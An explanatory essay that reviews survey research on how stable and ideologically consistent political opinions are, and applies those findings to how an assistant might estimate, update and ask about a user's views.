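Zaller and Feldman proposed that people usually carry around several considerations, meaning reasons to favor one side of an issue or the other, and that these often conflict. In their account, people answer a survey question by averaging whichever considerations are on their mind, which are more likely to include ones they have thought about recently. They disagreed with Converse, who took unstable answers to mean that people had no opinion, and with his critics, who took the instability for noise around a true opinion. They complained that "measurement error" was mostly another name for unexplained variation.

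In May 1987, a teacher taking part in a survey strongly favored more government services and spending because schools were in crisis. Asked the same question in June, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher needn't have changed their mind or felt torn in between, since the question had brought a different subject to mind the second time.

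In the 1987 survey, half of the respondents were asked to say what came to mind about each side of an issue before they answered. About three-quarters of them showed some sign of conflict, such as giving reasons for both sides. The other half explained their answers afterward, and between 36% and 48% of them showed signs of conflict, depending on the issue. People explaining an answer mostly give the reasons for it, so these lower figures are probably underestimates.

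Earlier questions can also bring considerations to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

Conversations with an assistant may work the same way. A user who has just been working on a letter about gun rights has been thinking about freedom from government, and might support a public insurance plan less than they would after getting a hospital bill. If so, an assistant would do better to store the reason along with the opinion. The teacher was worried about school funding in both months, so a note of that would have stayed accurate even when their view on government spending changed.

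Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, doubt that shifting considerations explain much of the instability. They typically asked people to choose between two invented political candidates, each described by a list of traits, and showed the same pair again after a few others. The repeat came too soon for people to have really changed their minds, and checks suggested that they didn't notice it. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people switched their choice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

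Leading people to think about the same things before both choices made almost no difference to how stable their choices were. In four experiments with questions from a national election survey, better-worded versions did not produce significantly more stable answers than the originals either.

Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is "intrinsic human stochasticity", a randomness in how people decide even when they know what they want. In one experiment, they asked people to vote for four offices and told them that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for each. Always choosing A gives the best odds, but 45% of people didn't. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half chose in this partly random way.

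This is good evidence that people don't always act on what they know, but it probably overstates how much they waver about politics. Some people may have spread their votes on purpose, and choosing between two invented candidates is harder than saying whether you want a public insurance plan. Haste also increases switching, since people who had two seconds to choose did little better than coin flippers, while about 26% of those with six seconds switched. An assistant should therefore give less weight to a quick click on one of two options than to an opinion the user has taken time to explain.

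Jenke and King also gave one of their surveys to 1,500 simulated respondents, which they created with Anthropic's Claude to match the real ones in age, party and other traits. The simulated respondents were much more consistent than the real ones. A developer who tests an assistant's memory on simulated users could easily conclude that real users' opinions are steadier than they are.

### Dividing an answer into three parts

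None of this measures how much of the variation in answers is noise and how much is personal opinion. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates both at once. Its data come from the political scientist David Broockman, who surveyed 1,137 Americans in early January 2014 and interviewed 513 of them again in late February. He asked 13 policy questions, each with a range of specific answers. The middle answer was the current policy, the answers on either side of it were the two parties' typical positions, and the rest were more extreme. Such specific options should reduce the vagueness that Achen complained about.

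Their model describes each person's position on each question as a sum:

Y* = βθ + ν + ε

Y* is the person's position on a continuous scale at the moment they answer. They can't report it directly, so they choose the option it falls under.

The term βθ is the ideological part. θ is the person's left-right score, which is the same for every question, and β is how closely answers to a question follow that score. If β is zero, the score doesn't help predict the answer.

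ν is the person's own stable opinion on that question, over and above what their score predicts. A conservative who has always wanted public insurance has a large ν on insurance and perhaps none on taxes. It stays the same from January to February.

ε is whatever changes between the two surveys. It covers careless answers, shifting considerations and real changes of mind.

Asking the same questions in two surveys makes it possible to separate the left-right score, personal opinion and instability. The model attributes correlations between answers to different questions to the left-right score. If someone is more liberal on insurance than their score predicts in both surveys, the difference counts as personal opinion. If they are more liberal in only one, it counts as instability. The model treats the three parts as independent, so their variances add up to the total, and each part accounts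 for a share of it.

On average, ideology accounts for 14% of the variation in answers, stable personal opinion for 42% and noise for 45%. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The square roots of these shares give the typical amount each source moves an answer. If the answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1, being one standard deviation more conservative overall moves a person's answer by about 0.37. A typical personal opinion moves it by 0.65, and typical noise by 0.67.

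Noise makes opinions look more loosely linked than they are, but they would still be loosely linked without it. If every question followed the left-right score equally closely, two answers would correlate at 0.14. Dividing by 0.56 to correct for noise gives a correlation of 0.25 between the stable opinions behind them, which leaves about three-quarters of the stable variation as personal opinion.

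These shares also help explain why an average of answers to 25 questions can be so stable. Averaging leaves the variance from left-right ideology intact but divides the variance from stable personal opinion and noise by 25, so ideology makes up about 80% of the variation in the average.

Lauderdale and colleagues also tried a version with two ideological dimensions instead of one, and compared people with more and less political knowledge. In the last three rows, the idiosyncratic share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

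| | Ideology | Idiosyncratic opinion | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one dimension | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, two dimensions | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| High political knowledge | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Low political knowledge | 12% | 37% | 51% |

People who know more about politics have opinions that are steadier and more ideological, but about as idiosyncratic as everyone else's. An assistant that notices a user is well informed has some reason to trust the opinions the user states, but it shouldn't assume that few of them are idiosyncratic.

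Broockman had also asked state legislators some of the same questions, but only once, so their personal opinions can't be separated from noise. On the issues that both groups answered, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens, so the low figure for the public isn't just a product of the method.

The shares also varied a good deal by issue. Opinions on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, were the most ideological. Immigration had the largest share of idiosyncratic opinion, and people's views on it were also among the most stable. Views on unions were the least stable. On these figures, an assistant would have more reason to remember a user's views on immigration than their views on unions. Hare's results suggest that views on immigration may have become easier to predict since then.

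Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of less knowledgeable people's other opinions, but among the worst for more knowledgeable people. The ranking of single issues is uncertain because it comes from about 500 people divided into two groups. Still, it suggests that the letter about guns could be decent evidence of a less knowledgeable user's politics but poor evidence of a more knowledgeable user's.

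People were also steadier about the direction of change they wanted than about how far it should go. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answers to three (one side, the current policy or the other side), the share of variation explained by ideology rose to 20%, and the share due to instability fell by the same amount. An assistant might therefore do better to remember that a user wants stricter gun laws than exactly how strict.

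### How far to trust the shares

These results come from 13 well-known issues in one country over eight weeks of 2014. Lauderdale and colleagues expect survey answers on less prominent issues to be less stable and to reflect less ideology and less idiosyncratic opinion. The people who took both surveys knew slightly more about politics than those who dropped out, so answers are probably somewhat less stable in the wider public.

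With only two surveys, the model can't separate noise from real changes of mind. That takes at least three surveys, because real changes make answers from neighboring surveys more alike than answers from distant ones, while noise doesn't. The model also doesn't allow for an opinion on one issue to change later opinions on others. *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint* (Nepaul and Stern, 2026) offers a way to study this by modeling several attitudes over time to identify the most influential ones.

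The idiosyncratic share is also an imperfect measure of personal opinion, because it includes everything stable that the left-right score misses. For example, someone who misreads a question the same way twice will appear to have a personal opinion. Adding a second dimension moved about ten percentage points from idiosyncratic opinion to ideology, so part of what looks personal is structure that a single score can't capture. This makes little difference to what an assistant should remember, but it means some seemingly idiosyncratic opinions are predictable from a fuller picture of the person.

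The time between surveys probably explains part of the apparent conflict between so much stable personal opinion and Freeder and colleagues' finding that people who disagree with their party keep changing their answers. Lauderdale and colleagues' shares imply a test-retest reliability of about 0.56 over several weeks, while single questions in the 1972–76 surveys averaged 0.43 over four years. The surveys differ in other ways, but some opinions that last a few weeks presumably don't last four years. An assistant can reasonably rely on a note of a user's opinion from last month and treat one from four years ago as weaker evidence.

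The studies also partly agree about which opinions last. Lauderdale and colleagues found that opinions on marijuana were among the most stable, and Freeder and colleagues found that marijuana was one of the exceptions where people kept their views even when their party disagreed.

*Idiosyncratic issue opinion and political choice* (Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, 2025), a book with newer evidence from Britain, compares three descriptions of voters. "Ideological" voters have opinions that follow one or a few dimensions. "Innocent" voters have few meaningful opinions, and their answers are either inconsistent or mostly repeat what their party says. "Idiosyncratic" voters have real opinions on some issues, often in combinations that no party offers.

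According to the publisher's description, the book uses a large panel survey from 2018–19 and finds some truth in all three. Idiosyncratic opinions were widespread and significantly affected people's political choices. This is useful evidence that these opinions aren't just noise, because a random answer about immigration wouldn't help explain how someone votes. It also means that two people can support the same party because of quite different opinions, and an assistant can't infer those opinions from the party alone.

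## What a liberal, conservative or moderate label says about specific opinions

Users sometimes tell an assistant their politics, which leaves it less to guess. Suppose the user with the gun letter writes "I'm a conservative" before asking about a public insurance plan. Most Americans describe their views with a label like this. According to Gallup, 35% called their views conservative in 2025, 33% moderate and 28% liberal.

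One label may not cover all of a person's politics, though. The Washington Times (2024) reported a Gallup poll that asked about social and economic issues separately. 33% of respondents called themselves liberal on social issues and 23% on economic issues, so at least one in ten were liberal on social issues but not on economic ones. A user who just writes "I'm liberal" hasn't told the assistant which kind of issue they mean.

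### Conservatives with liberal opinions

Political scientists distinguish between symbolic ideology, the label people choose for themselves, and operational ideology, the general direction of their opinions on policy. In *Conflicted Conservatism*, Ellis and Stimson (2012) estimate that roughly one in three self-described conservatives in the United States holds liberal views on both economic and cultural matters. These people nearly always outnumber the conservatives who hold conservative views on both. Hardly anyone identifies as liberal but holds conservative views.

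Ellis and Stimson think people with liberal opinions may call themselves conservative because the word has an attractive meaning outside politics. Someone who goes to church, lives in a traditional family and distrusts sudden change may feel like a conservative person and carry the word over to politics. Politicians probably encourage this, since conservative politicians use their label freely while liberal ones tend to avoid theirs and talk about particular programs. Not knowing what the words mean wouldn't explain the mismatch, because people would then pick the wrong label in both directions about equally often.

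Different kinds of conservatives also vote differently. The Monkey Cage's *The Multiple Meanings of “Conservative”* (2010) reports that 51% of "conflicted" conservatives, who hold liberal views, backed George W. Bush in 2000, compared with 65% of "moral" conservatives, whose conservatism is mainly about religion and culture.

The one-in-three figure depends on which questions are asked, and it may be out of date. Ellis and Stimson relied partly on questions about government spending, and many people who dislike spending in general like the individual programs. The political scientists Popp and Rudolph used different measures and found slightly more conflicted liberals (13%) than conflicted conservatives (10%). Partisan sorting has presumably made mismatches rarer since then.

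People can also mislabel their position on a single issue. Claassen, Tucker and Smith, in *Ideological Labels in America*, asked Americans for their positions on 14 issues and how they would label each position. More than 30% showed conflicted conservatism, attaching the conservative label to liberal positions, most often on education and welfare spending. About 20% did the opposite. So a user who asks for help defending "the conservative view" on school funding may want to spend more on schools.

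A label may be better evidence of which party a user supports than of what they want government to do. Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, surveyed 3,828 Americans. One group placed themselves on the usual seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Another group used a scale without the words "liberal" and "conservative", where one end stood for an active government that supports social change and the other for a government that upholds traditional values and intervenes as little as possible. Answers correlated with party at 0.58 on the usual scale and at 0.26 on the scale without the labels, where the most common answer among both Democrats and Republicans was the middle.

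Part of that drop probably comes from the new question. It puts traditional values and small government at the same end of the scale, so someone who wants traditional values and generous public insurance can only choose the middle. Still, many people don't seem to give the labels their textbook meanings. When Yeung and Quek asked whether each of four beliefs was liberal or conservative, respondents did little better than guessing. Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that people are better at telling which concrete statements sound liberal or conservative.

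### Why labels predict averages better than single opinions

Labels are still informative. Sabin-Miller and colleagues also asked their 508 respondents to place themselves on a slider from −50 (most liberal) to +50 (most conservative). The respondents then rated their agreement with ten statements on subjects such as wealth inequality, abortion and military spending. Self-placement explained about 61% of the variation in people's average position across the ten statements, which is a lot for one question.

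The averages were much milder than the labels. The line that best fits the data is

average policy position = 0.52 × self-placement − 8

Someone at +32, roughly where the slider marked a very conservative position, would be expected to average about +9, and someone at −32 about −25. Ten different statements could produce a different line, but other surveys have also found that Americans are more liberal on specific policies than in the labels they choose.

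Responses to some statements did not follow the overall pattern. Many conservatives, like liberals, wanted more help for the poor, and views on global trade varied little with the label. On abortion, wealth inequality and several other subjects, liberals gave similar answers while conservatives' answers varied widely. An assistant could therefore use the label to predict a liberal's views on those subjects better than a conservative's.

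When researchers asked people how liberal or conservative they were on trade and on corporate regulation, the answers followed people's general label fairly closely, although their agreement with actual policies did not. To learn a user's view of regulation, an assistant should therefore ask about specific policies, because asking whether the user is conservative on regulation may only reveal their general label.

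Averaging cancels out most of the noise and personal opinion in people's answers, so a label predicts the average much better than it predicts any one answer. If the label correlates equally with each of K answers, and any two answers correlate at ρ, then

share explained for one answer = share explained for the average × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Suppose any two of the ten answers correlate at 0.3. The fraction is then 3.7/10, so a label that explains 61% of the variation in the average explains only about 23% of the variation in a single answer. If single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, knowing the label reduces the typical error in guessing one from 30 points to about 26. For the average, the error falls from about 18 points to 11. A developer who tested an assistant only on users' average positions could conclude that it predicted their opinions well, even if its guesses about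 insurance were often wrong.

### Two users in the middle

Averages are especially misleading for people in the middle. Here are three made-up users, with positions from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right), where 4 is a moderate policy.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Taxes | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Guns | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Immigration | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 5 |

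Ana and Ben have the same score, and both might call themselves moderates. An assistant that assumed a middle position on every issue would be right about Ana but would miss Ben's positions by 2.5 points on average. Ben wants far more public insurance and far fewer gun laws than Ana, so a compromise on either issue would suit him badly. Even if the assistant offered him liberal, moderate and conservative answers, there might be no one type he would choose on every subject.

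Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that political scientists often misread scores like these. The scores usually come from yes-or-no questions, which record which side a person takes but not how far they go. Carla takes the conservative side four times out of four, so she would score as conservative as the scale allows, although all her positions are mild. Ben takes each side twice, so he would score as a moderate. On this argument, a left-right score measures how consistently someone takes one side, so a person with an extreme score doesn't necessarily hold extreme views.

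Broockman tested this with the survey questions that Lauderdale and colleagues later analyzed. On the typical issue, 18% of the public chose the moderate policy, and about 45% chose something more extreme than either party's usual position. People with middling scores were no more likely to support moderate policies than people with extreme scores. People who called themselves moderates were also no more likely to support them than people who chose the most extreme labels.

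Some of this could be noise, since people who answer carelessly can easily pick an extreme option. But Lauderdale and colleagues found a lot of stable personal opinion in the same data, so many combinations like Ben's are presumably real.

Sabin-Miller and colleagues also found more moderates like Ben than like Ana. Their respondents placed themselves on 13 separate issues, and moderates' positions varied more from issue to issue than liberals' did. The standard deviation for someone at the center was about 19 points, enough to reach from there to the slider's marks for somewhat liberal and somewhat conservative. People near the ends of a slider have less room to vary, but simulations suggested that this explained only about half of the pattern. The most conservative respondents' positions, however, varied about as much as moderates' did.

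### Do most people fit one scale after all?

*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) argues that genuine centrists like Ana are more common than Broockman suggests. Yes-or-no questions can identify them if a survey asks enough of them. Suppose a survey asks whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. A strong conservative might say yes to the first and a strong liberal yes to the second, while a centrist would say no to both. Someone who says yes to both probably isn't paying attention.

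Their statistical model compares three explanations for each person's answers to at least 20 questions. In the first, a person's position on a left-right scale determines how likely they are to give each conservative answer. In the second, each question has its own rate of conservative answers, and knowing one of a person's answers doesn't help predict another. In the third, the person answers as if by tossing a coin. They applied the model to 285,485 people surveyed between 2010 and 2018.

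| Best explanation of a person's answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A position on one left-right scale | 72.8% |
| Other views that one scale describes poorly | 20.7% |
| Answers as if at random | 6.5% |

A little over half of people with middling scores generally fit the scale. These centrists were also less likely than liberals and conservatives to hold positions that few others shared, contrary to what Broockman had found. Fowler and colleagues suggest that earlier studies made people in the middle look more extreme by including respondents who answered carelessly.

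Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the method exaggerates how many people fit the left-right scale. If each person's opinions are a dot on a map, the model represents the scale as a line, which it can place wherever it fits best. It has only two points to represent everyone else. One can move, and the other is fixed and represents random answers. Most dots will be closer to the line than to either point simply because a line covers more of the map. If the movable point is placed among people who are economically liberal and socially conservative, no point represents people with the opposite combination. The model then tends to assign them to the line, often near its middle, where it counts them as centrists.

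To see how much this could matter, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 people, including a third whose views on 15 subjects were unrelated to one another. The model classified about three-quarters of that third as fitting the left-right scale. In another simulation, they gave everyone's opinions the same correlations as in the real surveys but didn't divide people into types. The model still classified about the same share of people as fitting the scale.

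This is a serious problem for the 73% figure, though it doesn't establish the true share. Even if the figure were correct, it wouldn't justify assuming a whole bundle of opinions, because a left-right scale can explain someone's answers better than two poor alternatives and still predict many of them badly. Fowler and colleagues themselves allow for personal variation on every issue.

### Which opinions follow the label

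How much an assistant can assume also depends on the exact policy. Fowler and colleagues divided the people who fit their scale into conservative, middle and liberal thirds. The table shows how many in each third took the conservative position on each of six policies in surveys from 2016 to 2018.

| Conservative position | Conservative third | Middle third | Liberal third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the Paris climate agreement | 97% | 29% | 1% |
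| Repeal Obama's health care law | 94% | 48% | 4% |
| Ban late-term abortion | 89% | 63% | 31% |
| Oppose a ban on assault weapons | 74% | 30% | 7% |
| Oppose a higher minimum wage | 74% | 20% | 4% |
| Make abortion illegal | 27% | 7% | 2% |

An assistant that assumed people in the conservative third wanted to repeal the health care law would nearly always have been right. But if it had assumed they wanted to make abortion illegal, it would have been wrong about almost three-quarters of them, though most wanted to ban late-term abortions.

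Respondents in the middle third were split almost evenly on repeal, but 80% favored a higher minimum wage. Being moderate explains little of that support, because 68% of all respondents favored one. When public opinion is this lopsided, an assistant can guess a moderate's view fairly well without using the label.

These numbers overstate how useful labels are. The researchers sorted people into thirds by their answers to policy questions, including ones like these, rather than by the labels people choose for themselves, which almost certainly predict less.

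More recent data show how much people on the same side can differ. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) divides 10,357 American adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values. In the most hard-line group on the right, 81% want a national effort to deport undocumented immigrants. In the Pragmatic and Polite Right, which is conservative on economics but more moderate on race and immigration, only 27% do. The largest group on the left is economically liberal, yet 74% of its members think secure borders are extremely or very important.

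Pew Research Center finds that the groups on the right agree more about economics than about several other subjects, including abortion. The label "conservative" may therefore help more with the question about public insurance than with one about abortion. But roughly 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican have values that put them in a group on the left. The user with the gun letter could be one of them, and could call themselves a conservative and still want the public plan.

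## How much one known opinion tells about another, and when to ask

An assistant could use the letter to guess the gun owner's view of a public insurance plan. The variance shares that Lauderdale and colleagues estimated (14% ideology, 42% stable personal opinion and 45% noise) allow a rough estimate of how often it would be right. The hit rates below are new calculations from those shares, not figures from their article.

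### From shares to hit rates

The calculations assume that people's positions on each issue follow a normal bell curve, that every issue follows the left-right score equally closely, and that the public splits evenly on each issue. The assistant tries to guess which side of the median a user's stable opinion falls on. Its chance of being right is

P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between what the assistant knows and the user's stable opinion. Statisticians usually call this Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits Stieltjes with an earlier version. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63% here. In the made-up table of one hundred people it gave 70%, because that correlation was between yes-or-no answers, while this one is between the positions behind them.

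Stable opinion, ideological and personal together, makes up 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56 of the variation in answers. The correlation then depends on what the assistant has to go on:

- An answer on another issue has only ideology in common with the opinion the assistant wants to guess, so ρ = 0.14/√0.56, or 0.19. The guess is right 56% of the time.
- If the assistant somehow knew the user's left-right score perfectly, ρ would be √(0.14/0.56), or 0.5, and the guess would be right 67% of the time.
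- For one direct answer on the issue itself, ρ = √0.56, or 0.75, which gives 77%.

The same method works for combinations of evidence.

| What the assistant knows | Chance of guessing the right side |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| One answer on another issue | 56% |
| Four answers on other issues | 60% |
| Ten answers on other issues | 63% |
| The exact left-right score | 67% |
| One direct answer | 77% |
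| One direct answer and the exact left-right score | 79% |
| Two direct answers, some time apart | 82% |

An assistant can't predict a person's opinion on this subject with more than 67% accuracy from their opinions on other subjects, however many it collects, because those opinions contain no information about the personal part of this one. A single direct answer is better than all of them together. After that, even a perfect left-right score would add only about two percentage points, less than asking again some weeks later.

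The 67% is an average over everyone. A user one standard deviation to the right of center has a 72% chance of holding a conservative opinion on a given issue, and a user two standard deviations to the right has an 88% chance. Even an assistant that knew a user's exact score could be 90% sure of their opinion on an issue only if they were more than 2.2 standard deviations from the center, and such people make up less than 3% of the public.

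Guessing a whole bundle is harder still. If opinions on five issues were unrelated, one person in sixteen would be on the same side of all five by chance. The shares imply a correlation of 0.14 between survey answers, which raises the figure to about one in eight. Some people look mixed only because their survey answers are noisy. Between stable opinions the correlation is 0.25, and about 18% of people are on the same side of all five. So an assistant that assumed a full liberal or conservative bundle would be wrong about at least one of the five issues for more than four people in five. By the same calculation, about 37% of state legislators, whose answers follow ideology much more closely (55%), are on one side of all five.

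### Where the links are stronger

The averages include people who hardly follow politics and issues that have little to do with each other. Lauderdale and colleagues' estimates for different groups, and for answers reduced to the direction of change people want, give these hit rates:

| | One answer on another issue | Exact left-right score | One direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 56% | 67% | 77% |
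| High political knowledge | 59% | 71% | 79% |
| Low political knowledge | 55% | 66% | 75% |
| Everyone, direction of change only | 58% | 69% | 79% |

The last row may be the fairest test of an assistant that only needs to know which side a user is on. But none of these changes makes one opinion a good predictor of an unrelated one. A second ideological dimension helps a bit more. An assistant that knew a user's exact position on both dimensions would be right 73% of the time.

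One opinion predicts another better when the issues are closely related. Coppock and Green's questions about gay rights and religion had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. If the correlation is 0.5 and those questions are as noisy as the ones Lauderdale and colleagues studied, one answer predicts the user's stable opinion on a related question 73% of the time, nearly as well as a direct answer would. An assistant could reasonably use a person's view on same-sex marriage licenses to predict their view on hiring discrimination, but their view on guns would be little help in predicting either.

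Some researchers would also expect stronger links in general. Freeze and Montgomery argue that earlier work overstated how unstable and incoherent people's preferences are. If ideology accounted for half of stable opinion on the issues the parties fight over most, instead of the average of a quarter, an exact left-right score would correctly predict which side a person takes 75% of the time. In the Pew figures on health care, guessing that every Democrat thinks government is responsible for coverage and every Republican doesn't would also be right about 75% of the time, given equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. For a left-right score alone to be right 90% of the time, ideology would have to account for about 90% of stable opinion.

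Even when the parties differ widely, knowing someone's party doesn't always help in guessing their opinion. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023), 40% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats favored letting people carry concealed guns without a permit. Someone who guessed "opposes" for everybody would be right about three-quarters of the time, and learning each person's party wouldn't improve on that, because most people in both parties were opposed. The calculations above assume an even split, so they don't cover questions like this one.

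### What overconfidence costs

A guess that is right two times in three can be useful if the assistant treats it as a guess. Log loss scores such guesses by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever turned out to be true. A forecaster who says 90% loses 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. Developers use the same score to train language models to predict the next word, as *Everything Is Prediction* explains.

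Suppose the guesses are right two-thirds of the time, as they would be with an exact left-right score. The average loss depends on how confident the assistant is:

| Stated confidence | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% (no guess) | 0.69 |
| 67% (calibrated) | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.84 |

A forecaster is calibrated if things it calls 67% likely happen 67% of the time, and log loss is lowest on average for a calibrated forecaster. Here a calibrated guess scores only 0.06 better than a 50% guess, while claiming 90% scores about 0.14 worse. Claiming a confidence of p scores the same as saying 50% when p²(1 − p) = 1/8, which is true at 50% and at about 81%. An assistant that claims more than about 81% confidence in these guesses therefore scores worse than one that always says 50%.

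With only the letter about guns, the limit on stated confidence is much lower. A guess that is right 56% of the time scores worse than no guess once the stated confidence passes about 62%. At 90% confidence, the average loss is 1.07.

A model's stated confidence may not be a reliable sign of whether its guess about a user is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models expressed about the same confidence in their right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. The study tested questions with correct answers, not guesses about people, but it would be safer for developers to check how often a model's guesses about users are right and set its confidence from that.

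### Updating the guess about the gun owner

Bayes' rule tells an assistant how far each piece of evidence should move its estimate:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the user holds the opinion than if they don't. The assistant starts with how common the opinion is among the public, adjusts that estimate slightly for the user's other known opinions, and then adjusts it for anything the user has said about the subject itself.

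Suppose the user with the letter owns a gun. Pew Research Center's *Wide differences on most gun policies between gun owners and non-owners* (2021) reports that 44% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats own one, counting people who lean toward each party. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Starting from even odds, the user is a Republican with a probability of 69%. Since 41% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats think the government is responsible for health coverage, the chance that this user thinks so is

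0.69 × 0.41 + 0.31 × 0.90 = 0.56

Without knowing that the user owns a gun, the estimate would have been 65.5%. A user who owns a gun is less likely than average to want the government involved, but still more likely than not to want it. This assumes that gun owners and non-owners in the same party have the same views on health care, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

If the letter goes further and defends carrying a concealed gun without a permit, the evidence about party is stronger. In 2023, 40% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats held this view, a likelihood ratio of 4.4, so there is an 82% chance that the user is a Republican. The chance that they think the government is responsible for coverage falls to 50%.

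The result is different for a single government-run insurance program, which 17% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats want. The chance that the user wants one is 34.5% before the assistant knows anything about them, 28% if they own a gun, and 23% if they also defend carrying one without a permit. Even without the letter, the better guess was that the user opposes the program. The letter should make the assistant somewhat more confident in that guess, though far from certain.

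Then the user adds that nobody should go bankrupt because they got sick. Suppose people who think the government is responsible for coverage are four times as likely as others to say this. The gun owner's 56% would rise to 84%, and a stranger's 65.5% would rise to 88%. Gun ownership made a difference of more than nine points before the remark and less than five after it. A few more remarks about health care would make gun ownership almost irrelevant.

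If a user has taken the conservative side on ten unrelated issues, the shares imply about an 82% chance of a conservative view on the next one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if each answer were separate evidence would give 92%, which is too high because all ten answers are partly evidence of the same thing, the user's left-right score. An assistant with a long memory would have many chances to make this mistake.

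Knowing that someone owns a gun doesn't even settle their view on gun policy. In 2023, 43% of gun owners favored banning assault-style weapons. An assistant also can't safely infer someone's view on guns from their being on the right. In Pew Research Center's *Unconventional Right views on guns stand out from other typology groups*, the share who would be very or extremely comfortable with people openly carrying guns in public ranges from 12% to 70% across the four groups on the right.

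Language models don't necessarily update like this unless they are trained to. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then saw which one the user picked. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly went from 58% accuracy after one round to 81% after five. Three small models from 2024 stayed between 36% and 38%, little better than chance. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that models without this training often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

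Qiu and colleagues then trained the three models to imitate the Bayesian program, and the models reached between 68% and 76%. This worked better than training them on the flights users really wanted. The Bayesian program often guessed wrong in the early rounds, but its guesses were reasonable given what it had seen, and the models seem to have learned from them how much to conclude from a little evidence. Training an assistant on users' true opinions might likewise teach it to sound sure of those opinions too early.

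### When to guess, ask or answer neutrally

Even a well-calibrated estimate doesn't tell an assistant what to do. It can guess and fit the answer to the guess, ask the user, or give a neutral answer that would serve people on either side. The expected costs are:

- guessing: e × L
- asking: q + e′ × L
- answering neutrally: n

Here e is the chance that the guess is wrong, and e′ is the chance of still being wrong after asking. L is the loss from an answer fitted to the wrong opinion, q is the user's loss from being asked, and n is the user's loss from getting a neutral answer instead of one that fits. The assistant should pick the option with the smallest loss.

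Asking is therefore better than guessing only if (e − e′) × L is greater than q. If the assistant knows just one of the user's opinions on another subject, e is 44%, and a direct answer lowers the error to 23%, so asking must burden the user less than 21% as much as a wrong answer would. If the assistant knows the user's exact left-right score, asking reduces the error by only 12 points, from 33% to 21%.

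The examples below apply the rule to three requests the gun owner might make. The penalties are made up, and the penalty for asking a question is always 1.

| Request | Cost of a wrong guess | Guess | Ask | Answer neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the public plan would work | 10 | 4.4 | 3.3 | **1** |
| Draft a letter to a senator about the plan | 10 | 4.4 | **3.3** | 8 |
| Pick an example to open with | 1 | **0.4** | 1.2 | 0.8 |

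Most of an explanation would be the same for supporters and opponents, so a neutral answer loses little. A letter to a senator usually has to take a side, so the assistant should ask which one. The table makes asking look worse than it is here, because the user's answer settles which side the letter should take. A badly chosen opening example does little harm, so the assistant may as well guess.

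People seem to make roughly this trade-off themselves. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as being a bartender whose customer wants to know what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only cocktails or only soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. People who didn't know which kind the customer preferred tended to list all the drinks when there were only four, but to ask when there were eight. In a second experiment, people were more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, though the effect was fairly small.

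Their model treats a complete list much like a neutral answer. A fitting answer is worth 1, an ill-fitting one is worth 0, and the complete list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the value lost to its length. Guessing beats listing everything only when the chance of error is smaller than δ. So if the assistant has only the letter about guns, a neutral answer on insurance is better than a guess unless the neutral answer loses at least 44% of the value of a fitted one. A neutral answer to a factual question seems unlikely to lose that much.

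In decision theory, the value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate this value for each possible question and ask only if it exceeded the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed threshold such as "ask if less than 80% sure" doesn't account for what is at stake, so developers have to retune it for each task.

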